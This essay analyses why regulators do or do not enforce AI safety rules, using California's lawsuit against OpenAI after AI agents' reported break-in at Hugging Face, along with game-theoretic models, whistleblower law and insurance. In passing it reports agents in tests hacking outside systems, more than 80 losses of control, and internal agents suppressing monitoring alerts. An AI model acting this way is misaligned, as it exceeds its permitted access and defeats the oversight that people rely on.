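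A court could also decide that the break-in at Hugging Face was not a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 requires developers to report. A loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The older laws don't require death or bodily injury.

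President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a group of federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. A general law on business practices that has applied to shops and banks for decades may also be safer from federal interference. Bonta hasn't given this as a reason for using such a law, but he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

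### What OpenAI could have to pay

The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

A company with $70 billion in annual revenue earns that amount in three minutes. SB 53 allows penalties per violation up to 400 times as high as those under the laws the state chose.

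The total penalty depends mostly on what a court counts as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, counting about 240,000 separate communications at $1,250 each. The table applies the maximum of $2,500 per violation to several ways of counting. The last two rows use invented numbers.

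| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each incident reported by OpenAI | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that took part in the July attack | about 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each day of testing without proper monitoring | 365 | $1.8 million |
| Each customer who received a misleading safety statement | 1 million | $5 billion |

To reach the last figure, the state would have to prove that the statements were misleading and reached a million people. A judge could also set a much lower amount per violation.

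The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. Such profits can far exceed the fine. Of the 1 billion euros Volkswagen paid in 2018, only 5 million was a fine, the most that German law allowed, and the other 995 million was the company's gain from the violation. OpenAI's gain will be harder to calculate. Volkswagen sold the cars, while OpenAI was testing experimental models, so the state would have to show how careless testing led to earlier or more profitable products.

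A court order could hurt OpenAI more than any penalty California is likely to win. The state wants the court to make the company monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The order would force OpenAI to do work it allegedly skipped, and every later test would take longer. If its rivals faced no similar order, OpenAI could lose part of its lead.

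Nuisance cases can be slow and unpredictable. Several California counties and cities joined a nuisance case over lead paint that began in 2000. A judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion in 2014, an appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioid painkillers. If the case against OpenAI took as long as the lead paint case, the race would probably be over before any court order took effect, unless the judge granted a temporary order.

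### Why California sued anyway

The state could lose much more than the $400,000 penalty. If the case reduced the taxable gains of OpenAI's Californian shareholders by $1 billion, the state would lose up to $133 million at the top tax rate, more than 300 times the penalty. The Los Angeles Times reports that California's $366 billion of AI-related venture capital this year is about 90 percent of the US total, but also that it is three times as much as all other states combined, which would make it about 75 percent. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but on either figure, California depends on the industry more than any other state does.

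But Bonta does not write the budget. Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, and voters judge him on how he enforces the law. In the inspection game's terms, his own stake is small and he gets public credit for catching a violation. A finance minister with the same powers might have chosen differently. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law go towards enforcing consumer-protection law, but the money was hardly a motive, since $400,000 would not pay the nine lawyers listed on the complaint, including Bonta, for a year.

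Suing one company also costs the state less than restraining the whole industry. Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in California too, so if OpenAI lost $1 billion in sales and its Californian rivals gained $700 million of it, the state's economy would lose only $300 million. The state therefore has an incentive to single out one company, as OpenAI complains it has done, even if Bonta had good reasons to begin with OpenAI. He said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

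The investigation also took the state unusually little effort, because Hugging Face had discovered the attack and reported it publicly, and OpenAI and outside researchers had published detailed accounts. By the autumn, ignoring the violation would have embarrassed the state. Governor Gavin Newsom had also moved towards stricter oversight by then, with an executive order and two new laws on AI safeguards.

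The state's stake may have had more influence earlier, when politicians wrote the rules. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill that Meta and OpenAI had opposed. He then set up a group of AI leaders and experts whose work became the basis for SB 53, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The vetoed bill would have tied fines to the cost of computing, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million. Newsom objected that the earlier bill was not the best way to protect the public, and he may have been right. But a government that wants to spare an industry can quietly write a weak law, which leaves its prosecutors little to enforce.

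### Shortcuts without a victim

If the agents in the July attack had misbehaved only inside OpenAI, nobody outside the company would have known. The state learned of more than 80 losses of control because OpenAI admitted them to the attorney general's office. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outsiders have found. When a company never runs a test, there is even less evidence, because there is no attack or victim and perhaps no record.

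*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions that tell a model how to behave. An investigator judging this monitoring needs to know how often it failed. According to the complaint, OpenAI has not given California a full list of incidents, and a company with no public scandal would probably not be subpoenaed.

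For the same reason, the lawsuit is weak evidence of how California would treat a hidden shortcut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent enforcer would sue in 95 percent of cases as notorious as this one, and an enforcer with a large stake would sue in 80 percent. An observer who initially thought California equally likely to have either kind should now put the chance that its enforcer is independent at 54 percent. Now suppose investigators find an unreported shortcut in a company's files, and an independent enforcer would sue in 60 percent of such cases, but one with a large stake would sue in only 10 percent. A lawsuit would then raise the observer's estimate from 50 to 86 percent.

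Other states' lawsuits have the same limitation. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to children and adults. Those states have much less AI investment to lose than California, but they too sued on behalf of people who could describe what had happened to them.

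### The federal government

The federal government has taken the opposite approach to California's. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, and his administration's main response to the break-ins was the voluntary Accord. Federal officials, unlike California's attorney general, are responsible for competing with China, so they may worry that delaying an American developer helps a Chinese one.

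The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is nevertheless investigating several AI companies. It can demand documents, so it could find shortcuts that never caused a public incident. But it can rarely fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order first and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The penalty was large, about 9 percent of Facebook's revenue in the previous year, but it came seven years after the order, which is a long time in an AI race.

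The FTC has also let the president's AI policy affect its enforcement. In 2024 it took action against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write false customer reviews. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review earlier cases that might burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, citing the plan. The commissioners also argued that the original case was legally weak, so they might have cancelled the order anyway. But a developer now under investigation has reason to expect the FTC to take arguments about innovation seriously.

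President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Both had fixed terms, which Congress had created to protect commissioners from presidential pressure. A commissioner who can be fired for displeasing the president has more reason to protect the president's own stake in the industry.

Yew and Judge, whose work Tran and colleagues discuss, argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that suit the companies. The Accord fits this description, since the companies promised internal controls and the government kept the powers it could later use against them. Federal agencies can still bring cases while the Accord is in force. Bonta and attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress in September for binding rules.

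### The European Commission

The European Commission gains much less than California from American AI companies' profits, so it might be stricter. Its requests for information in August 2026 don't show whether it is, because they were only a first step and don't mean that it has found a violation.

The EU has meanwhile delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps choose job applicants. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026. Most of these duties will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, but it also presented the delay as help for European competitiveness. It did not postpone its powers over general-purpose models, which mostly affect American companies.

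The United States can give the Commission a stake in the outcome by threatening European exporters. In September 2025, the Commission's trade chief held up a fine against Google while he waited for lower American tariffs on European cars, according to Reuters. A few days later the Commission fined Google 2.95 billion euros, and President Trump threatened to retaliate. Pressure over tariffs seems to have delayed the fine without preventing it. The official who decides on the fine has to consider carmakers' lost sales, even though they have nothing to do with Google's conduct.

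Regulators can also set fines well below the legal maximum. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple 500 million euros and Meta 200 million under the EU's law on large digital platforms. The law allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and each fine was only about 1.5 percent of that maximum. Trade pressure may have contributed, but lower fines were also justified because the rules were new and the violations had not lasted long.

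European businesses increasingly depend on American models, so taking one off the market would hurt them as well as its developer. Ordering the developer to isolate its test systems better would hurt them much less. The Commission's treatment of Mistral would be a better test of its independence, because the EU has an economic interest in Mistral itself. If the AI Office demanded the same evidence from Mistral as from OpenAI and punished similar violations equally, European officials could show that they were enforcing a safety rule and not merely defending their own industry.

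## Who can act when the enforcer does not

If California's attorney general had decided that suing OpenAI would cost the state too much, others could still have put pressure on the company. Customers can leave, journalists can investigate, employees can report what they know, and victims can sue. Insurers can raise their prices, and other governments can open their own cases. But most of them lack either evidence of a safety shortcut or the power to punish it.

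### Users who check the regulator's record

A regulator that depends on adoption for its income can gain from enforcing if users check its record and refuse AI systems under a lax regulator. For this version of their game, Alalawi and colleagues derive a formula for when enforcement pays. If *b* is the regulator's income from adoption, its net gain from enforcing is

−*c* + *bx* + (*r* − *v*)*x*(1 − *y*).

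Here *x* is the share of users who follow the record, and the rest never adopt. As before, *y* is the share of developers who work safely, *c* is the cost of rules and monitoring, *v* is the cost of punishing, and *r* is any reward for catching a violator. The table uses the modellers' values of 4 for income and 0.5 for *v*, and sets *r* to 0.

| Users who follow the record | Developers who work safely | Gain from enforcing if *c* = 0.5 | Gain from enforcing if *c* = 5 |
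|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3.5 | −1 |
| 100% | 0% | 3 | −1.5 |
| 50% | 100% | 1.5 | −3 |
| 10% | 100% | −0.1 | −4.6 |

When all users follow the record and all developers comply, the gain from enforcement is *b* − *c*, so enforcement is profitable if the regulator's income (*b*) exceeds its costs (*c*). Unlike a bounty, this income still gives the regulator a reason to enforce when there are no violators left to catch.

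If developers comply, one user in eight is enough to make enforcement worthwhile at a cost of 0.5, but no number of users is enough at a cost of 5. In the simulations with high costs, following the record even reduced adoption of unsafe AI systems that would still have been somewhat useful.

The model leaves out users who adopt AI whatever the regulator does. These users would not change a regulator's choice, because it would earn the same from them whether or not it enforced, but they could weaken the arrangement over time. Once every regulator enforces, users who check records get the same products as users who don't. If checking takes any effort, people will stop doing it, and regulators can then relax enforcement.

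Alalawi and colleagues assume that users can judge regulators, but did not test this on real people. Someone who opens ChatGPT in Ohio doesn't choose between a version supervised by California and one supervised by Brussels. Published ratings mostly cover developers rather than regulators. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, credited OpenAI with strong external testing in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in the same month as the Hugging Face attack. The credit may have been fair, but outside tests of a finished model don't show how well a company monitors its experimental ones.

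Businesses that buy AI for thousands of employees have more reason to check a regulator's work. To help them, Alalawi and colleagues suggest a register that links each model to the evaluations it has undergone. Regulators could also announce which tests they plan to run, so outsiders would notice if any were skipped.

In aviation, a foreign regulator can put pressure on a lax one without passengers having to act. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the country regained its rating in 2023. Because Mexico wanted its airlines to succeed, the restriction gave it a reason to improve its inspections. An AI regulator could face similar pressure if countries with large markets accepted its approvals only while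 it did its job.

### What the press can do

Someone has to tell users which developers or regulators to trust. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators to the game, meaning journalists and other opinion leaders. A commentator can pay *k* to investigate and always be right, or skip the work and be wrong with probability *w*. A correct recommendation improves its reputation by *R* and a wrong one damages it by *L*. If all users follow the recommendations, investigating pays when

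*w*(*R* + *L*) > *k*.

With *w* = 0.5 and *R* = *L* = 1, an investigation is worth at most 1. If it costs 5, as a technical investigation of an AI company might, *R* + *L* must exceed 10 for the investigation to be worth its cost.

When commentators investigate developers, safe development can last if this condition holds and a developer earns more from sales than it spends on safety. Regulators then stop enforcing because commentators do their work. When commentators investigate regulators instead, the regulator's income must also exceed the cost of enforcement, and the punishment must exceed the developer's cost of safety. Reporting on a regulator therefore can't make it enforce rules when enforcement costs more than its income.

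Balabanova and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the four roles. The models playing commentators usually investigated when a correct report earned them enough reputation. Those playing regulators mostly did not enforce, even when commentators could expose them, which contradicts the theory.

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, remove the regulator altogether. Users can adopt every product, refuse every product, follow a free outlet that guesses, or pay for one that judges developers correctly with probability *q*. If everyone follows the careful outlet, a safe developer makes a sale with probability *q* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *q*. Safe work is more profitable if

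(2*q* − 1)*s* > *f*,

where *s* is the value of a sale and *f* the cost of safety. For a sale worth 0.4, an outlet that is right 90 percent of the time makes safety worthwhile up to a cost of 0.32. At 60 percent accuracy, the limit falls to 0.08.

Readers must also consider the outlet worth paying for. In the main example, a subscription costs 0.1, a safe product gives the user a payoff of 0.4, and an unsafe one gives a payoff of -0.8. With these payoffs, subscribing is better than adopting every product only while fewer than about 82 percent of developers work safely. Above that share, readers cancel their subscriptions and developers can take shortcuts again. This cycle appears in the simulations and resembles the one between inspectors and offenders.

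Sometimes the press never gains influence. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried almost 1.2 million starting points, and 38.6 percent ended with every developer taking shortcuts and every user refusing AI. In one example, an industry that began with half its developers working safely cycled, while one that began with 45 percent collapsed. Smaller simulated populations, whose members occasionally tried something new at random, escaped the collapsed state.

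The model covers only harm to a product's own users, so it fits a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice better than the attack on Hugging Face. ChatGPT customers lost nothing in that attack, so they had no selfish reason to leave. The model also assumes that each user follows one outlet and that outlets are unbiased.

Newspapers may influence developers more by informing officials than by persuading customers. On 4 August 2026, several state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter about the Hugging Face attack, and the copy from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cites reports by Reuters and Tom's Hardware. The press can also change a company's conduct directly. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention a 2024 Vox investigation into contract terms that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the terms after the story, which relied on leaked documents.

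### Employees who report a shortcut

Employees can see test records and ignored alerts that customers and journalists cannot. For example, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, which an outsider could hardly have discovered alone.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds with an outside detector, employees exposed 17 percent, the media 13 percent, auditors 10 percent and the US Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. The sample can't include frauds that nobody discovered, but the results suggest that official supervisors often learn about misconduct from others.

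California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. Under the Labor Code section reproduced by Counsel Stack, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk or that the developer has broken the state's frontier AI law.

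Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and hold quarterly briefings for officers and directors, except those the report implicates.

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, a court order protecting the employee stays in force while the company appeals. But the employee can sue only over the retaliation, not over the safety shortcut.

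SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also protected contractors, according to the California State Assembly. In San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy calls the final text disappointing because it protects so few people and covers so few threats. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a breach of SB 53.

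The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not protect outside evaluators and counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves at least fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. An engineer worried about a poorly monitored test might not be able to show a danger of that size. If the developer's published framework never promised better monitoring, the engineer might not be able to show that the developer violated it either.

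An employee also can't force the attorney general to act on a report. California's public-records law does not cover these reports, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. This protects the employee's identity but makes it harder for the public to notice when the state ignores a warning. The employee can report to a federal authority instead, but SB 53 does not list journalists among the protected recipients.

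The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, goes further. It protects contractors as well as employees. They may go public if an authority takes no appropriate action, normally within three months, or at once if the authority is likely to be colluding with the company. A regulator with an undisclosed stake in the industry may not count as colluding, but the time limit applies whatever its reason for inaction.

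Even with legal protection, employees may not be willing to risk their careers. In the fraud study, 82 percent of the named employees said they had been fired, pushed out or given different duties. Financial rewards seem to make employees more willing to report. The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue over fraud against the government, even if the Justice Department declines to join, and keep up to 30 percent of what the government recovers. In health care, where such cases are common, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. SB 53 offers no such reward, and an AI safety employee may own company stock worth far more than any part of a $1 million fine.

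### Watchdogs and private lawsuits

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treats it as OpenAI's first with high cybersecurity capability, although the company had no definitive evidence that it reached that level.

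OpenAI's published framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

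The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By late November, it had announced no action on the allegation. The office may have found no violation, may still be investigating, or may never have looked. The Midas Project can't take the matter to court itself, because SB 53 gives the public no right to sue a developer for violating it.

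Watchdogs can petition an official, which could embarrass him, but they can't compel him to answer or act. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to revisit the deal that let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit company, according to the Economic Security Project (2026). The groups argued that evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman had revealed failures in how OpenAI was run.

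People harmed by an AI system can sue under ordinary law. By November, OpenAI faced more than 30 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the Hindustan Times. Such plaintiffs have no stake in the company's success, and a court can make the company hand over its internal records. But they can sue only after an injury, so nobody can sue this way over a skipped test that causes no harm. Even under the Unfair Competition Law that Bonta used, a private person must have lost money or property to sue.

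American environmental law gives private groups a wider role. Under the Clean Water Act, people affected by pollution can sue the polluter themselves, but they must first give the authorities 60 days' notice. If the authorities are already pursuing the case diligently, the private suit can't go ahead.

In 1992, Laidlaw, a waste company in South Carolina, tried to exploit this rule. When an environmental group announced that it would sue over mercury in a river, Laidlaw asked the state's regulator to sue first. The company's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day before the group could sue. A judge ruled that this was not diligent enforcement and let the group's case continue. The case led to a penalty of $405,800, and in 2000 the US Supreme Court upheld the group's right to sue.

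California could add a similar right to SB 53 and have a judge decide whether the state's own case is serious. Developers would face more weak or opportunistic claims, and a rival could fund some of them. That problem would be smaller if private groups could recover their costs but all penalties went to the state.

A watchdog could also sue the regulator instead of the developer. EU privacy law lets people go to court if a regulator doesn't respond to their complaint within three months. In 2013, before that law existed, the Austrian student Max Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States. The data protection commissioner in Ireland, where Facebook has its European headquarters, declined to investigate. Schrems challenged that decision in court, and in 2015 the EU's highest court ruled that the regulator had to examine such complaints.

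### Insurers

A liability insurer pays for the harm its client does to others, so it loses money when the client is careless. If it expects a 2 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion claim, it has to charge at least $20 million a year. A developer that halves the risk by isolating its tests better could save up to $10 million a year without any accident or court case. The insurer can also ask for test records and refuse to cover a company that won't provide them. Like an auditor, it wants to keep a paying client, but it also has to pay for the harm if it overlooks a danger.

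To offer that discount, the insurer has to distinguish a 2 percent risk from a 1 percent risk. Car insurers can estimate risk from millions of accidents, while AI insurers have a short record of incidents involving models that soon become obsolete. One faulty model could also cause losses at thousands of companies at once, so an insurer can't rely on premiums from unaffected clients to cover the losses. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers wanted permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies.

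An insurer also cares only about losses up to the policy's limit, much as a developer can lose no more than it is worth. Insurance may weaken the developer's own incentive to prevent harm, since the insurer pays for part of it. An insurer would not cover the penalties California wants from OpenAI, because state law forbids insurance against penalties that the attorney general wins under the Unfair Competition Law. The developer would have to pay these penalties itself, which preserves its incentive to avoid them but gives the insurer no reason to help.

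American nuclear operators share the cost of large accidents. If the damage exceeds a plant's own $500 million of cover, every operator must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, so each could lose money if another is careless. A similar pool for AI developers would give rivals a financial reason to report one another's shortcuts. But the nuclear scheme also limits the industry's total liability, so victims or taxpayers might bear the remaining cost of the worst accidents.

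### A second public enforcer

Another government can act without waiting for a victim or an insurance claim, and several are already pressing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and its Attorney General accuses both the company and Altman personally of putting speed to market ahead of users' safety. Pennsylvania joined the August letter about the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). But a small commercial stake does not guarantee action. Neither Pennsylvania nor Iowa depends on AI investment as California does, yet California was the first state to sue over the attack.

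Adding enforcers can make it more likely that nobody acts. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose each enforcer gains 4 if anyone punishes the developer, and each enforcer that brings a case gives up 1. A single enforcer always acts. If two enforcers each decide without knowing what the other will do, each acts 75 percent of the time in equilibrium, which leaves a 6 percent chance that neither acts and a 56 percent chance that both do. With eight enforcers, the chance that nobody acts rises to 21 percent, and two or more still bring cases 44 percent of the time. Agreeing on who leads would prevent both the inaction and the duplicated work.

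If the first enforcer has such a large stake that it never acts, adding a single enforcer without that stake raises the chance of a case from zero to 100 percent. Adding a second enforcer with the same stake as the first leaves the chance at zero.

Europe's privacy regulators show that a second body can correct a lenient one. Ireland's regulator leads most EU cases against American technology companies because their European headquarters are there, but regulators in other countries can object to its draft decisions. In the WhatsApp case, Ireland proposed a fine of 30 to 50 million euros, and after the other regulators objected, the final fine in 2021 was 225 million. In a case about data transfers by Meta, Facebook's parent company, Ireland proposed no fine. The European board of regulators overruled it, and Meta had to pay 1.2 billion euros in 2023, ten years after Schrems first complained.

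Such disputes slow cases down, which matters more in an AI race than in a privacy case. Several governments may also punish the same shortcut. The combined fines could then exceed what deterrence requires, and a wrongly accused developer would have to defend itself several times. Their rules can also differ. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York will allow 72 hours. A developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours, but it couldn't obey two courts that ordered incompatible changes to its test systems.

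One set of national rules would avoid these conflicts, but it could leave a single enforcer with a conflict of interest in charge. In November 2025, 36 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress not to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, though they were also defending their own powers. Congress could set common reporting rules and still let the states enforce them, with one state leading each case and the others free to step in if it stalls.
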